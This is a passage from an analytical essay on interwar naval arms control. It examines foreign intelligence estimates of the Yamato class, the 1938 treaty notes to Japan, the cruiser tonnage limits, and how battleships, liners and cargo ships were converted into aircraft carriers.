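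Japan chose such large ships because it expected to have fewer of them. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, quotes secret testimony by the navy minister that reached the American attaché in Tokyo in 1936. The minister said that freedom from the treaties would let Japan build ships suited to its own needs and so gain "an advantage which obviates the necessity for numerical equality". The treaties had held Japan to 60 per cent of the American battle line, so its navy competed on size, which foreigners found much harder to judge than numbers.

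According to the blog Weapons and Warfare, Japanese designers drew up about two dozen versions of the *Yamato* class, from 49,000 to 69,000 tons, before the navy approved one in March 1937. The yards then had to widen and lengthen their building facilities and dredge deeper approaches. The navy took great care to keep rivals from judging the ships' size and power. The naval yard at Kure laid the *Yamato*'s keel on 4 November 1937 in a dry dock, with a roof over part of it and a huge rope curtain to block the view. At Nagasaki, where Mitsubishi built her sister *Musashi*, workers hung a camouflage net weighing 400 tons. The navy banned all photography. In its own documents, it called the 18.1-inch (46-centimetre) guns "40 cm", the size of an ordinary 16-inch gun.

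Even without the screens, an observer would have underestimated the *Yamato*'s weight. She was so wide that she drew only four feet more water than Japanese battleships 30,000 to 40,000 tons lighter.

Despite all this, foreigners knew how many ships there were. The NavWeaps essay, which relies mainly on John Prados's history of American intelligence against the Japanese navy, quotes a January 1938 report by the American attaché, Captain Harold Bemis. He wrote that Japan had two battleships under construction, each well over 35,000 tons, and was planning "a third and possibly a fourth". Only the *Yamato* had been laid down by then. The Nagasaki yard laid down the *Musashi* in March 1938, and the third and fourth ships followed in May and November 1940. Bemis had the number of ships right more than two years before the last two were laid down.

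None of this necessarily required seeing a ship. Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, reported that the attachés in Tokyo were already analysing the Japanese naval budget and thought Japan might build one or more battleships of up to 50,000 tons. The British ambassador had told him in confidence that the Japanese were testing 18-inch guns. He was right about the calibre, but he cannot have been describing the *Yamato*'s own guns, because Japan did not finish the first of them until March 1938.

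The table shows how the number, tonnage and guns fared in later American estimates.

| Date and origin | Ships | Tonnage | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1936, attachés in Tokyo | one or more possible | up to 50,000 | 16-inch or larger |
| January 1938, Bemis | two building, a third and possibly a fourth planned | well over 35,000 | 16-inch |
| November 1941, American attaché | one in service, another due by the end of the year | 40,000 | nine 16-inch |
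| October 1942, Office of Naval Intelligence | not stated | 35,000 | nine 16-inch |
| February 1944, analysts of an aerial photograph | not stated | at least 60,000 | 18-inch |
| August 1944, Office of Naval Intelligence | not stated | 40,000 | smaller than 18-inch |
| Actual | two completed as battleships, a third as a carrier, a fourth scrapped unfinished | 62,315 | nine 18.1-inch |

The estimates of size did not steadily improve. In 1938 the British, German and French attachés all estimated 45,000 tons and the Italian 46,000, possibly rising to 50,000, while the Soviet attaché thought the ships would barely exceed 35,000. By 1942 the Office of Naval Intelligence had adopted a figure about as low as the Soviet one. The false name for the guns also misled the Americans, who intercepted a message about "special type 40 cm" ammunition in October 1943 and took it as evidence for 16-inch guns.

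In February 1944 an American reconnaissance aircraft caught one of the *Yamato*-class battleships at the edge of a photograph of Truk, a Japanese base in the Pacific. Interpreters correctly judged that she had 18-inch guns. Ship designers calculated that she must weigh at least 60,000 tons to carry them, but then argued that so large a ship would be impractical. Some intelligence officers accepted the larger figures that summer, after a captured Japanese clerk explained his navy's jokes about its "special type" guns. By April 1945 American staff officers were planning around the guns' true range. NavWeaps uses this record to reject the common story, repeated by Weapons and Warfare, that the Americans learned the ships' size only after the war. The correction looks right, but even on this account the first good measurement came more than two years after the *Yamato* entered service.

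An error of this size is easy to make, because underestimating each of her dimensions by about 10 per cent gives 45,000 tons, the figure most of the attachés reported in 1938.

The count also had errors. According to *Japan intended to launch two battleships in 1941* (Warships Research, 2024), the American attaché's report of November 1941 also included two nonexistent "pocket battleships", small fast ships with heavy guns like those Germany had built. He expected the second large battleship by the end of the year, but the *Musashi* did not enter service until August 1942. American suspicion was sometimes correct. *A BIGGER NAVY*, a newspaper report from early 1938 held by Papers Past, says that people in Washington believed Japan was building more carriers than the six it had reported. Japan had in fact laid the keel of another, the *Shokaku*, the previous December.

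This case weakens both premises about battleships. Their size did reveal them, because a programme on that scale needed money, dredging and new docks, and foreigners could follow all three. But visibility also depended partly on the owner. Japan could not hide that it was building battleships, but it could hide most of what mattered about each one. The case is also an unusually hard test, since Japan had left the treaty system and did not have to notify anyone of what it was building. During the fourteen years of the Washington limits, the count of Japanese battleships was hardly tested, because Japan completed no battleships in that period.

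### The notes of February 1938

The uncertainty about the *Yamato* also mattered legally. Britain, the United States and France had agreed in a 1936 treaty to a limit of 35,000 tons, but Article 25, an "escalator clause", let them exceed the treaty's limits if a country outside it authorised, built or acquired a ship that did so. According to the Press Association's *NAVAL ARMAMENTS*, a British minister told the House of Lords in July 1937 that the Admiralty would watch Japan carefully and that Britain could invoke the clause if it found such a ship.

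By February 1938 the three governments were suspicious enough to ask Japan directly, and they delivered notes in Tokyo on 5 February. Eden told Parliament two days later that there had been "persistent and cumulative reports" of oversized Japanese ships, according to Hansard (1938), the record of its debates. One member, in a question, put them at 43,000 tons, and Time reported 46,000. The British note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *TEXT OF NOTES* (1938), gave Japan until 20 February to reply. Britain could not measure the ships itself, so it would assume that Japan was building or had authorised ships beyond the limits if Japan did not answer or gave no assurances.

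On 12 February Japan refused to supply the information. According to the Press Association's *DETAILS REFUSED*, it objected that nobody could logically infer oversized ships from its refusal. Japan was ready to discuss limits on the overall size of fleets, but it argued that limits on individual ships and exchanges of information would only push countries to compete in numbers. An accompanying statement said that a country with smaller forces than Britain's or America's could not risk disclosing its plans. A week earlier, an official of the Japanese Admiralty, quoted in Papers Past's *STRONG CRUISERS*, had said more bluntly that an assurance about 35,000 tons would be a step back toward "the yoke of the ratio system".

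The Americans now had to decide which article of the treaty to invoke. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records that the US Navy wanted to use Article 25. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in London, preferred Article 26, a general safeguard for changed circumstances, because he thought the government could not certify that Japan had authorised or built such ships.

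Secretary of State Cordell Hull agreed with Davis about the evidence. On 8 March 1938, in a telegram to London marked "OK F.D.R.", he wrote that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship outside the limits (Hull, 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). The *Yamato*'s keel had been laid in dock at Kure four months earlier. Hull argued instead that Japan's refusal to give information itself affected American security. He also read the right to depart from the treaty as covering the size of ships, although Moffat had understood Article 26 to cover only the current year's building programme.

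On 30 June the three powers raised their limit to 45,000 tons and left the maximum gun at 16 inches. Britain signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day, so by the time the *Bismarck* was launched in 1939 her true weight was within Germany's new limit. The British government told Parliament that 45,000 tons was more than it had wanted but was the lowest limit the powers could agree on (Hansard, 1938). It planned to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. The pressure for larger ships came from the United States. Navy General Board, a naval-history site, describes American sketches from early 1938 that began at just over 49,000 tons.

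So the Admiralty's forecast was half right. A large excess did show, and every foreign attaché in Tokyo expected the ships to be over 35,000 tons. But their reports amounted to a shared suspicion, which the American government did not think met the standard of its own treaty. The reports also didn't establish how large the excess was, and the new limit was 17,000 tons below the displacement of the ship that had prompted it. This may have made little difference, because according to Hoffman the Americans chose to keep their battleships small enough for the Panama Canal.

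### The line at 10,000 tons

Measurement mattered less because the treaty mostly needed only to tell very large ships from much smaller ones. The biggest modern cruisers in 1921 were the British *Hawkins* class, which weighed about 9,750 tons and had 7.5-inch guns. The capital ships then under construction weighed more than 30,000 tons. No new ships fell between these sizes, so nobody could have mistaken one type for the other.

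Older ships did fill the gap. The United States still had armoured cruisers of roughly 14,000 tons with 8- or 10-inch guns, a type that battlecruisers had made obsolete. The four smallest Italian battleships on the treaty's list were lighter still. But the definition applied only to future ships, so the drafters were relying on a gap between recent designs.

They also put the line at the lower edge of the gap between cruisers and battleships, about 250 tons above the *Hawkins* class and more than 20,000 tons below the battleships under construction. Although no plausible error in tonnage could have led to a battleship being classed as a cruiser, an error of 3 per cent could have led to a large cruiser being classed as a capital ship.

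All five powers then built "treaty cruisers" of about the maximum size, 10,000 tons, since no navy had much reason to build smaller ones if its rivals did not. Britain could not afford 70 of these, so at the failed Geneva conference of 1927 it proposed a separate class of light cruisers, limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. The London treaty of 1930 created a class of light cruisers, with guns of up to 6.1 inches, but left their maximum size at 10,000 tons.

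The same thing happened at the new limit. The United States built the *Brooklyn* class of light cruisers, which displaced close to 10,000 tons and carried fifteen 6-inch guns. Japan gave each *Mogami*-class cruiser fifteen 6.1-inch guns, then replaced them with ten 8-inch guns after the treaties had lapsed.

With so many ships now right at the boundary, small errors in tonnage mattered much more. Under a strict reading of the 1922 definition, the *Gorizia*, which Italy laid down in 1930, was an undeclared capital ship, and so was any Japanese heavy cruiser over the limit. Nobody treated them that way, and a cruiser with 8-inch guns was no match for a battleship. But rivals who could count every large warship afloat could still be wrong about how many capital ships a country legally had if they misjudged the ships' tonnage.

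The 1922 treaty also influenced the design of small aircraft carriers, because a carrier of 10,000 tons or less did not count against the national allowance. Japan designed the *Ryujo*, which it began in 1929, to weigh about 8,000 tons. A carrier that size could hold few aircraft, so the navy added a second hangar on top of the first during construction. This made the ship tall and unstable, and she had to return to the dockyard for strengthening and ballast soon after entering service.

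By then she no longer escaped the limit, because the 1930 treaty had redefined carriers by purpose, whatever their displacement, and counted small ones against the allowance. The treaty also banned guns above 6.1 inches on carriers of 10,000 tons or less (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Changing the definition worked better than lowering the tonnage threshold would have, since navies could have responded to a lower threshold by building still smaller carriers.

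The 1936 treaty tried to restore a gap between cruisers and battleships that shipbuilders had filled. Until 1943, the parties could not build cruisers of more than 8,000 tons or with guns above 6.1 inches. They also could not build ordinary capital ships below 17,500 tons, or any capital ship with main guns smaller than 10 inches. Naval Gazing says the lower limit on capital ships was meant to stop a navy from building another treaty cruiser and calling it a battleship.

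Under these rules, a ship declared at 8,000 tons would have had to be 9,500 tons overweight to match the smallest permitted capital ship. That is more than three times the worst excess Hoffman reports for a cruiser, so outsiders could have told cruisers from capital ships even with poor estimates of their weight. The gap could narrow, however, because a party that decided other countries' cruisers threatened its security could notify the others and again build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons. Every other party then had the same right.

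## Battleships, carriers and merchant ships that were converted

A navy that wanted more warships than a treaty allowed could build in secret, lie about tonnage, or rebuild a ship of one kind as another. Conversion worried the American government even before the Washington conference met. A cable of October 1921, held by Papers Past, reported that the Americans were paying close attention to the arming of merchant ships. Its writer thought it would be futile to cut navies without also limiting the use of commercial fleets in war. Britain owned the world's largest merchant fleet, so if a few guns could make a liner a match for a warship, every battleship the powers scrapped would leave Britain relatively stronger.

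Hughes shared this worry. He reasoned in the last clause of his plan (Harding and Hughes) that a merchant fleet matters more as navies get smaller, and he asked for rules on converting merchant ships for war.

The premise that battleships had no civilian counterpart is therefore partly a claim about conversion. Between 1914 and 1945, navies rebuilt capital ships as aircraft carriers, restored a disarmed battleship, made carriers out of liners and colliers, and put guns on passenger ships, but none turned a merchant ship into a battleship.

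### The rules on conversion

Article XIV of the 1922 treaty barred the parties from preparing merchant ships for "warlike armaments" in peacetime, except that they could stiffen decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches. The drafters thus accepted that navies would arm liners in wartime, and tried only to limit peacetime preparations to guns no heavier than a light cruiser's. The article did not mention flight decks, hangars or aircraft lifts.

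The drafters took more trouble over the capital ships that the parties had agreed to scrap. A navy could sink such a ship, break it up or, for one ship at a time, use it as a target. The work had two stages. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, the navy had to make each ship incapable of fighting by removing or destroying the following:

- the guns, the revolving parts of the turrets and the machinery that worked them
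- the range-finders and other instruments for aiming
- the ammunition, mines and torpedoes
- the wireless sets and any platforms for aircraft
- either the conning tower (the armoured command post) and all the side armour, or all the main engines.

A ship due for scrapping had to be sunk or broken up within eighteen months, unless the navy was keeping it as a target. *Time* reported that the US Navy sent the State Department its list of scrapped ships at the end of that period. The list included the *Constitution*, *United States*, *Constellation* and *Ranger*, four of the six battlecruisers in the 1916 programme.

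Article XIII also banned turning a ship marked for scrapping back into a warship, except as Article IX allowed. Under Article XXII, a party fighting a war that affected its naval security could suspend almost all its obligations, including the limits on new battleships, but not this ban. The drafters evidently kept it in force during wartime because they saw a partly dismantled battleship as the quickest way to get an extra one.

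### Capital ships rebuilt as carriers

Article IX made an exception. It let each party build up to two carriers of 33,000 tons, above the normal maximum of 27,000, and "in order to effect economy" it let them use two capital ships that they would otherwise have had to scrap. The carriers still counted against the national allowance for carriers. Somogyi and Blanton call the conversions a perhaps unintended consequence of the limits on battleships, but the negotiators wrote them into the text. Somogyi and Blanton argue more convincingly that navies liked the idea because they had nearly used up their battleship tonnage but had most of their carrier tonnage left.

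American designers produced a plan for an aircraft carrier on 18 February 1922, twelve days after the treaty was signed. The drawing, in the Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* (2008), shows a ship 850 feet long at the waterline, with eight 8-inch guns and a speed of 34 knots (39 miles an hour). It lists the ship's weight as 38,830 tons in normal condition and 33,000 tons by the treaty's definition.

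The speed came from the battlecruiser's engines. The French magazine *Le Yacht*, which Warships Research's *American Lexington Class Battlecruisers* (2025) summarises, reported that the carriers would keep the original 180,000-horsepower machinery. Foreigners could therefore follow a conversion in the press, although the magazine got the ships' names wrong. It called them the *Fore River* and the *Cambden*, apparently confusing the ships with the places where they were being built. The *Lexington* was at the Fore River yard and the *Saratoga* was at Camden, New Jersey.

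According to MaritimeQuest's *Lexington Class Aircraft Carriers Class Overview*, the Americans stopped work on both battlecruisers on 8 February 1922 and reordered them as carriers on 1 July. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Lexington IV (CV-2)* gives 14 December 1927 as the date the *Lexington* entered service, and lists her speed as 34.25 knots and her capacity as 81 aircraft. The table compares the two American ships with the other main conversions of this kind. Tonnages are standard displacement where a carrier has one, and many are approximate.

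| Carrier | Begun as | Tonnage as a carrier | Period of conversion | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington* | American battlecruiser, 43,500 tons | 36,000 | July 1922 to December 1927 | Lost in the Battle of the Coral Sea, May 1942 |
| *Saratoga* | American battlecruiser, 43,500 tons | 36,000 | July 1922 to November 1927 | Survived the war; sank as a target in a 1946 atomic test |
| *Akagi* | Japanese battlecruiser, about 41,000 tons | 26,900 (declared) | 1923 to March 1927 | Attacked Pearl Harbor; lost at Midway, June 1942 |
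| *Kaga* | Japanese battleship, about 40,000 tons | 26,900 (declared) | 1923 to March 1928 | Attacked Pearl Harbor; lost at Midway, June 1942 |
| *Béarn* | French battleship, about 25,000 tons | 22,000 | 1923 to May 1927 | Too slow for fleet work; ferried aircraft |
| *Courageous* | British light battlecruiser, about 19,000 tons | 22,500 | 1924 to 1928 | Lost to a submarine, September 1939 |
| *Glorious* | British light battlecruiser, about 19,000 tons | 22,500 | 1924 to 1930 | Lost to German battleships, June 1940 |
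| *Shinano* | Japanese battleship, about 62,000 tons | 65,000 | mid-1942 to November 1944 | Lost to a submarine ten days after entering service |

The American and Japanese ships of the 1920s are clear examples of conversion under Article IX. Japan first chose the battlecruisers *Akagi* and *Amagi*, but the earthquake of September 1923 wrecked the *Amagi*'s hull, so the navy used the *Kaga* instead. (Somogyi and Blanton describe the *Kaga* as a battlecruiser, but Hughes's plan lists her among the battleships.) Japan declared both carriers at just under 27,000 tons, so by those figures it needed Article IX only for permission to reuse the hulls.

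The treaty's rules apply less clearly to the British and French ships. The *Courageous* and *Glorious* were fast, lightly armoured ships from the First World War, with four 15-inch guns each. They were not among the 22 capital ships that Britain could keep, although the treaty's definition for future construction would have counted ships with such guns as capital ships. As carriers, they were well below the 27,000-ton limit. The *Béarn* was an unfinished hull from 1914, which France could reuse because the duty to scrap ships in 1922 did not apply to France.

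Britain had begun even earlier with the *Eagle*. It bought the hull, an unfinished Chilean battleship, in 1918 and started converting it into a carrier that year, although Somogyi and Blanton write that the British converted the ship to meet treaty requirements. Article VIII classed carriers that existed or were under construction in November 1921 as experimental. This only let a navy replace them early, and the replacements still had to fit within its total. Somogyi and Blanton mistakenly take it to mean that the experimental carriers were exempt from the limits.

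These conversions did not strain the treaty much, because they started with known warships and ended with carriers that counted under another ceiling. They were also slow. The *Lexington* took nearly five and a half years from the conversion order to entering service, whereas the American carriers *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, designed as carriers and begun in 1934, were in service by 1938. Tight budgets explain part of the difference, but rebuilding a capital ship clearly did not save time.

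Japan began the *Shinano* as the third battleship of the *Yamato* class, but decided to finish her as a carrier after losing four carriers at Midway. The US Navy did not know that she existed, so its count of Japanese carriers left out a ship of about 65,000 tons. When the submarine *Archerfish* sank her in November 1944, American intelligence at first doubted that the target had been a carrier, then credited the crew with sinking a much smaller one.

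The London treaty of 1930, in the text at NavWeaps, also covered ships that were only partly carriers. It let navies fit flight decks to capital ships, cruisers and destroyers without counting them as carriers, but no existing capital ship could be given a landing deck. In 1943 Japan replaced the rear turrets of the battleships *Ise* and *Hyuga* with a hangar and catapults. The aircraft could take off but not land on board, and neither ship ever launched them in battle.

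### The *Hiei*

Japan's *Hiei*, spelled "Hiyei" in the treaty texts, was the only battleship that a navy disarmed under the treaties and later restored. It entered service in 1914 as a battlecruiser with eight 14-inch guns in four turrets. The 1930 treaty required Japan to give up the *Hiei* but let Japan keep it as a training ship. Britain could likewise keep the *Iron Duke*, and the United States either the *Arkansas* or the *Wyoming*.

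The rules for converting a ship to a training ship were much less strict than the rules for scrapping one. The owner had to remove the conning tower, the torpedo tubes, the thick side armour between the first and last turrets, any ammunition not needed for target practice, and enough boilers to limit the ship to 18 knots. But it could keep three turrets with their guns. The *Hiei* had four, so she lost only a quarter of her main armament. The treaty called for removal of the turret and armour, and removal or "mutilation" of the tubes and boilers, so a government could comply in full by removing the parts and storing them.

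Beyond that, the parties relied on a promise not to use such ships for fighting. Japan kept it for as long as the treaties lasted. Around the time they expired at the end of 1936, its navy began rebuilding the *Hiei*, and the work lasted until January 1940. The rebuilt ship had all eight guns, new engines, a speed of almost 30 knots and a new tower above the bridge, which the navy used to test ideas for the *Yamato*.

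The Hiei fought for less than a year. She escorted the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor, and in November 1942 she fought American cruisers and destroyers at close range off Guadalcanal. An 8-inch shell disabled her steering, and aircraft attacked her throughout the next day. She was the first Japanese battleship lost in the war.

The *Hiei* shows that removing a ship's parts is a weak guarantee against rearmament, but also that replacing them takes time. Restoring her took about three years, compared with four for the *Yamato* from keel to service. The *Hiei*'s return raised the Japanese battle line from nine ships to ten. Rivals already had her name and former strength in their records, and could have missed the change only by overlooking several years of heavy work in a naval dockyard. The other two navies never restored their ships. Throughout the war, the Americans used the *Wyoming*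 to train gunners and the British used the *Iron Duke* as a base ship at Scapa Flow in Scotland.

The parts that negotiators listed for removal from the *Hiei* were mainly armour, heavy guns and the machinery to operate the guns. These separated a battleship from a large ship that could not fight as one, and a merchant ship had none of them. The case is only indirect evidence about civilian counterparts, since the *Hiei* was a warship all along.

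### Carriers from merchant ships and auxiliaries

A carrier did not need most of those things. Its main weapon was its aircraft, which the treaty left unlimited. The ship needed a long flat deck, a hangar below it, lifts between the two, and storage for fuel and bombs. A liner or tanker already had the length and much of the space.

The first carrier with a full-length flight deck was converted from an unfinished liner. Before the war, a Scottish yard had been building the *Conte Rosso* for an Italian company. The Royal Navy bought the hull in 1916, and the ship entered service as the *Argus* in September 1918. The first American carrier, the *Langley*, had been the collier *Jupiter*, which carried coal to the fleet.

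A history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1962) quotes Commander Whiting, an officer involved in the *Langley*'s conversion, admitting that the navy had been wrong to think it would be either cheap or quick. Congress provided the money in July 1919, and the navy expected the ship by January 1921. Work did not start until March 1920, and the ship entered service two years later. Whiting blamed the end of the war, after which workers and suppliers were "taking a breathing spell".

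| Carrier | Begun as | Tonnage as a carrier | Time to convert | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Argus* | Italian liner | 14,500 | 2 years, to September 1918 | Trained pilots and ferried aircraft; survived both wars |
| *Langley* | American collier | 11,500 | 2 years, to March 1922 | Trained the first American carrier pilots; became a seaplane tender |
| *Zuiho* | Japanese submarine tender | 11,300 | about 1 year, to December 1940 | Fought at Santa Cruz; lost at Leyte Gulf, October 1944 |
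| *Shoho* | Japanese submarine tender | 11,300 | about 1 year, to the winter of 1941–42 | Lost in the Battle of the Coral Sea, May 1942 |
| *Junyo* | Japanese liner | 24,000 | 15 months, to May 1942 | Fought at Santa Cruz; survived the war |
| *Hiyo* | Japanese liner | 24,000 | 17 months, to July 1942 | Lost in the Battle of the Philippine Sea, June 1944 |
| *Long Island* | American cargo ship | about 8,000 | under 3 months, to June 1941 | Trained pilots and ferried aircraft; survived the war |

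The American navy took two years to convert the *Langley* into a carrier, starting in 1920, and less than three months to convert the *Long Island* in 1941. The second conversion was simpler, with a basic flight deck built over a modern cargo hull, and by then the navy had two decades of experience and a reason to hurry. Estimates of a rival's conversion time based on peacetime work would have been far too long.

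Japan prepared its conversions in advance. In the mid-1930s it laid down two submarine tenders, the *Tsurugizaki* and the *Takasaki*, with a design that let it finish or rebuild them as carriers. They became the *Shoho* and the *Zuiho*. Somogyi and Blanton list them only as light carriers that Japan ordered at that time, leaving out the conversion, which is what matters for a treaty. Under the London treaty of 1930, an auxiliary such as a tender was exempt from the limits only if, among other conditions, it had no equipment for receiving aircraft from the air. A ship could meet that condition when inspected and stop meeting it a year later. An observer who recorded two tenders in 1936 would have been right, but by early 1942 both ships were carriers.

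The *Junyo* and *Hiyo* began as the largest passenger liners Japan had ever laid down. The government paid about 60 per cent of the cost, and in return the navy had the builders make the decks stronger and further apart than passengers needed, and leave room for aircraft lifts. Both ships were laid down in 1939, when the treaties no longer bound Japan, but it is not clear that Article XIV would have forbidden the work. Extra height between decks is not obviously a preparation for "warlike armaments", and a shipping company might want it for other reasons.

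Britain and the United States made far greater use of merchant hulls. They needed aircraft to protect convoys in the middle of the Atlantic, beyond the range of most land-based aircraft, and a small, slow carrier was good enough for this. The first British one, the *Audacity*, was a captured German cargo ship that took about five months to convert in 1941. It had no hangar, so its few fighters stood on deck in all weathers. The fighters drove German bombers away from several convoys before a submarine sank the ship that December.

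American yards then built more than a hundred of these escort carriers, many of them for Britain. Some were converted from finished or half-built cargo ships and tankers. Others were built as carriers from the start, but with similar hulls and engines, in yards that normally built merchant ships. One of these, the industrialist Henry Kaiser's yard in Vancouver, Washington, delivered fifty *Casablanca*-class carriers between July 1943 and July 1944. Each had a standard displacement of about 8,000 tons, so none would have counted as a carrier under the 1922 definition, which began at 10,000 tons. Together the fifty displaced about 400,000 tons, three times the whole American allowance for carriers.

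The premise fails most clearly here, because carriers did have a civilian counterpart. A navy could take over an existing liner or cargo ship, or order carriers from yards that had only built merchant ships. Vaynman and Volpe discuss merchant aircraft carriers only in a footnote, but most carriers of this size had such civilian origins.

### Liners with guns

In the 1920s people feared a simpler conversion than any of these, which was mounting guns on merchant ships. At Geneva in 1927, Britain proposed phasing out 8-inch guns on cruisers in favour of 6-inch ones. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927), an American account of the talks, this plan had a hidden advantage for Britain, which had forty or more liners and other large merchant ships that could carry 6-inch guns. These ships would be targets for 8-inch cruisers, but they would be worth much more if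 every cruiser had 6-inch guns. Civilian ships therefore did complicate arms control in the 1920s, but in the negotiations over cruisers.

*Time* reported in the same period that American naval officers had long worried about fast British liners such as the *Mauretania*, which could become "light fighting units" once fitted with guns. The *Mauretania* was a poor example. The British government had helped pay for her on condition that she could serve as an armed cruiser, but when war came in 1914 the Admiralty decided she was too large and burned too much coal. She carried troops and wounded men instead.

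The number, at least, was about right. When the next war began, the Royal Navy took over around fifty liners and fitted them with old 6-inch guns. Each conversion took a couple of months. The navy called the ships armed merchant cruisers and used them mainly to patrol and escort convoys.

Two of them met much stronger German warships. The *Rawalpindi*, a passenger liner of about 16,700 gross tons (a measure of internal volume, not weight), was patrolling south-east of Iceland on 23 November 1939 when she ran into the battleships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*. She had eight 6-inch guns, while each German ship had nine 11-inch guns and thick armour. The *Rawalpindi* hit the *Scharnhorst* once, to little effect, and was a burning wreck well within an hour. She lost 238 of her crew.

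The *Jervis Bay*, a converted liner with seven 6-inch guns, was the only escort of an Atlantic convoy when the *Admiral Scheer* attacked it on 5 November 1940. The *Scheer*, one of Germany's "pocket battleships", had six 11-inch guns that could fire more than twice as far as the liner's. Captain Edward Fegen steered straight for the *Scheer* while the convoy scattered. His ship lasted a little over twenty minutes and lost about 190 men. The *Scheer* caught five of the merchant ships, but the delay and the approach of night saved most of the convoy.

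One armed merchant ship did defeat a proper warship. In November 1941 the Australian light cruiser *Sydney* approached what looked like a Dutch freighter off Western Australia. The ship was the *Kormoran*, a German cargo vessel with hidden 5.9-inch guns and torpedo tubes, and she opened fire at about a thousand metres. The *Sydney* sank with all 645 of her crew. The *Kormoran* was also badly damaged, and her crew had to abandon her. She defeated the *Sydney* mainly because her disguise let her open fire from so close. At normal fighting range the cruiser would have had the advantage. Even at a thousand metres, a 5.9-inch shell could not have got through a battleship's armour.

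A merchant ship could change roles more than once. The British liner *Pretoria Castle* became an armed merchant cruiser in 1939 and an escort carrier in 1943, then went back to her old company after the war and carried passengers again under a new name.

### Why no liner became a battleship

No merchant ship was converted into a modern battleship. Something close had been possible sixty years earlier, during the American Civil War, when both sides bolted iron plates to river steamers and used them as armoured gunboats. This was feasible because the armour was only a few inches thick and the fighting took place in calm water.

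Merchant ships sometimes passed for battleships. In 1914 the British fitted fourteen of them with wood and canvas turrets so that German observers would miscount the fleet. The disguise could mislead somebody counting from a distance, but the ships could not have fought. One of them, the liner *Merion*, was posing as the battlecruiser *Tiger* when a submarine torpedoed her in the Aegean in 1915.

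The obstacle was weight, and where it had to go. A square foot of steel plate one inch thick weighs about 40.8 pounds. Suppose a yard tried to protect a liner of the *Rawalpindi*'s size, about 548 feet long and 71 feet wide, with 12 inches of armour on each side, in a belt 400 feet long and 20 feet high, and 4 inches on the deck above:

- sides: 2 × 400 × 20 × 12 × 40.8 pounds = about 3,500 tons
- deck: 400 × 71 × 4 × 40.8 pounds = about 2,070 tons.

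If the hull at the waterline fills three quarters of the rectangle around it, each extra foot of draught supports about 830 tons, so the armour alone would push the liner down by nearly 7 feet. Leaving the cargo ashore would offset much of that. But cargo sits low in a ship, while armour has to go along the sides and across an upper deck, where its weight would put the liner in danger of capsizing.

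A battleship's guns would also have been hard to fit to a liner. The *Rawalpindi*'s 6-inch guns weighed about 7 tons each without their mountings, and a crew could work them on a strengthened deck. A 16-inch gun weighed more than 100 tons. It had to sit in a rotating armoured turret, on top of an armoured cylinder that ran down through several decks to the magazines, and the surrounding structure had to absorb the recoil. Each of the *Yamato*'s three turrets weighed about 2,500 tons, as much as a large destroyer. Shipbuilders designed a battleship around these cylinders, and fitting them to a finished liner would have meant cutting out most of the ship's middle.

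Underwater protection was just as hard to add. A modern battleship had several walls running lengthwise inside each side of the hull, with the spaces between them empty or filled with liquid, to absorb the blast of a torpedo. A liner's boiler rooms and holds reached almost to the outer plating. Navies did attach bulges to the outside of older battleships, but the bulges supplemented inner walls and heavy armour that those ships already had.

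A navy that rebuilt a liner this thoroughly would still have needed the same turrets and armour plates as for a new battleship. The liner could supply only the hull, which was the easiest part to make. Very few factories could make the turrets and plates. Thick armour came from steelworks with huge presses and furnaces that could harden one face of a plate while leaving the back tough. Heavy guns needed special lathes and pits, and turrets could take longer to make than hulls.

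British battleship building depended heavily on having turrets available. Britain built the battlecruisers *Renown* and *Repulse* in about twenty months during the First World War, partly because it could use turrets already on order for other ships. The navy later designed the *Vanguard*, Britain's last battleship, to reuse the 15-inch guns and turrets it had stored after converting the *Courageous* and *Glorious* into carriers in the 1920s. The *Vanguard* still took from 1941 to 1946 to build and missed the war. *Naval Gazing* says, in a discussion with readers, that no country has ever begun a proper battleship after entering a war and finished it in time to fight, though the *Renown* and *Repulse* would be exceptions if battlecruisers counted.

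The treaty made these factories scarcer. Naval Gazing notes that the building holiday severely damaged the private British firms that made battleships, and that Admiral David Beatty, one of the British delegates, had argued for slow, continuous construction instead. As the holiday went on, countries had less capacity to break it quickly.

### How good the converted carriers were

A defender of the premise could reply that a converted merchant ship was a poor substitute for a real carrier. If so, liners and cargo ships were counterparts of carriers only in the sense that the *Rawalpindi* was a counterpart of a cruiser. The objection has some merit. The *Junyo* and *Hiyo* could make about 25 knots, whereas Japan's best purpose-built carriers, the *Shokaku* and *Zuikaku*, could make 34. The two converted ships also had unreliable engines, and the *Hiyo* missed the Battle of Santa Cruz in October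 1942 because of a breakdown. Escort carriers managed only 16 to 19 knots, too slow to keep up with a battle fleet. By 1939 the *Argus* was too small and slow to be more than a second-line ship.

But the objection does not fit the carriers converted from capital ships well. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were slightly faster than the purpose-built *Yorktown*. The *Akagi* and *Kaga* were slower than the purpose-built *Soryu* and *Hiryu* but took more aircraft to Pearl Harbor. All four Japanese carriers were lost at Midway to the same kind of attack. The *Ranger*, the first purpose-built American carrier, was less useful than the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The navy had wanted several ships of 13,800 tons, and *Carrier Evolution IV* attributes that size partly to legal reasons. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga* had taken 66,000 of the 135,000 tons allowed, which left exactly enough for five such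 ships. Congress authorised only one, in 1929. It proved too small and slow for the Pacific and spent most of the war in the Atlantic.

Conversions also made up most of the navies' carriers. When the Washington limits expired, the five treaty powers had fourteen carriers, not counting the *Langley*, which the Americans were turning into a seaplane tender. Ten of the fourteen had begun as other kinds of ship. The other four, the American *Ranger*, Britain's *Hermes* and Japan's *Hosho* and *Ryujo*, were carriers from the start.

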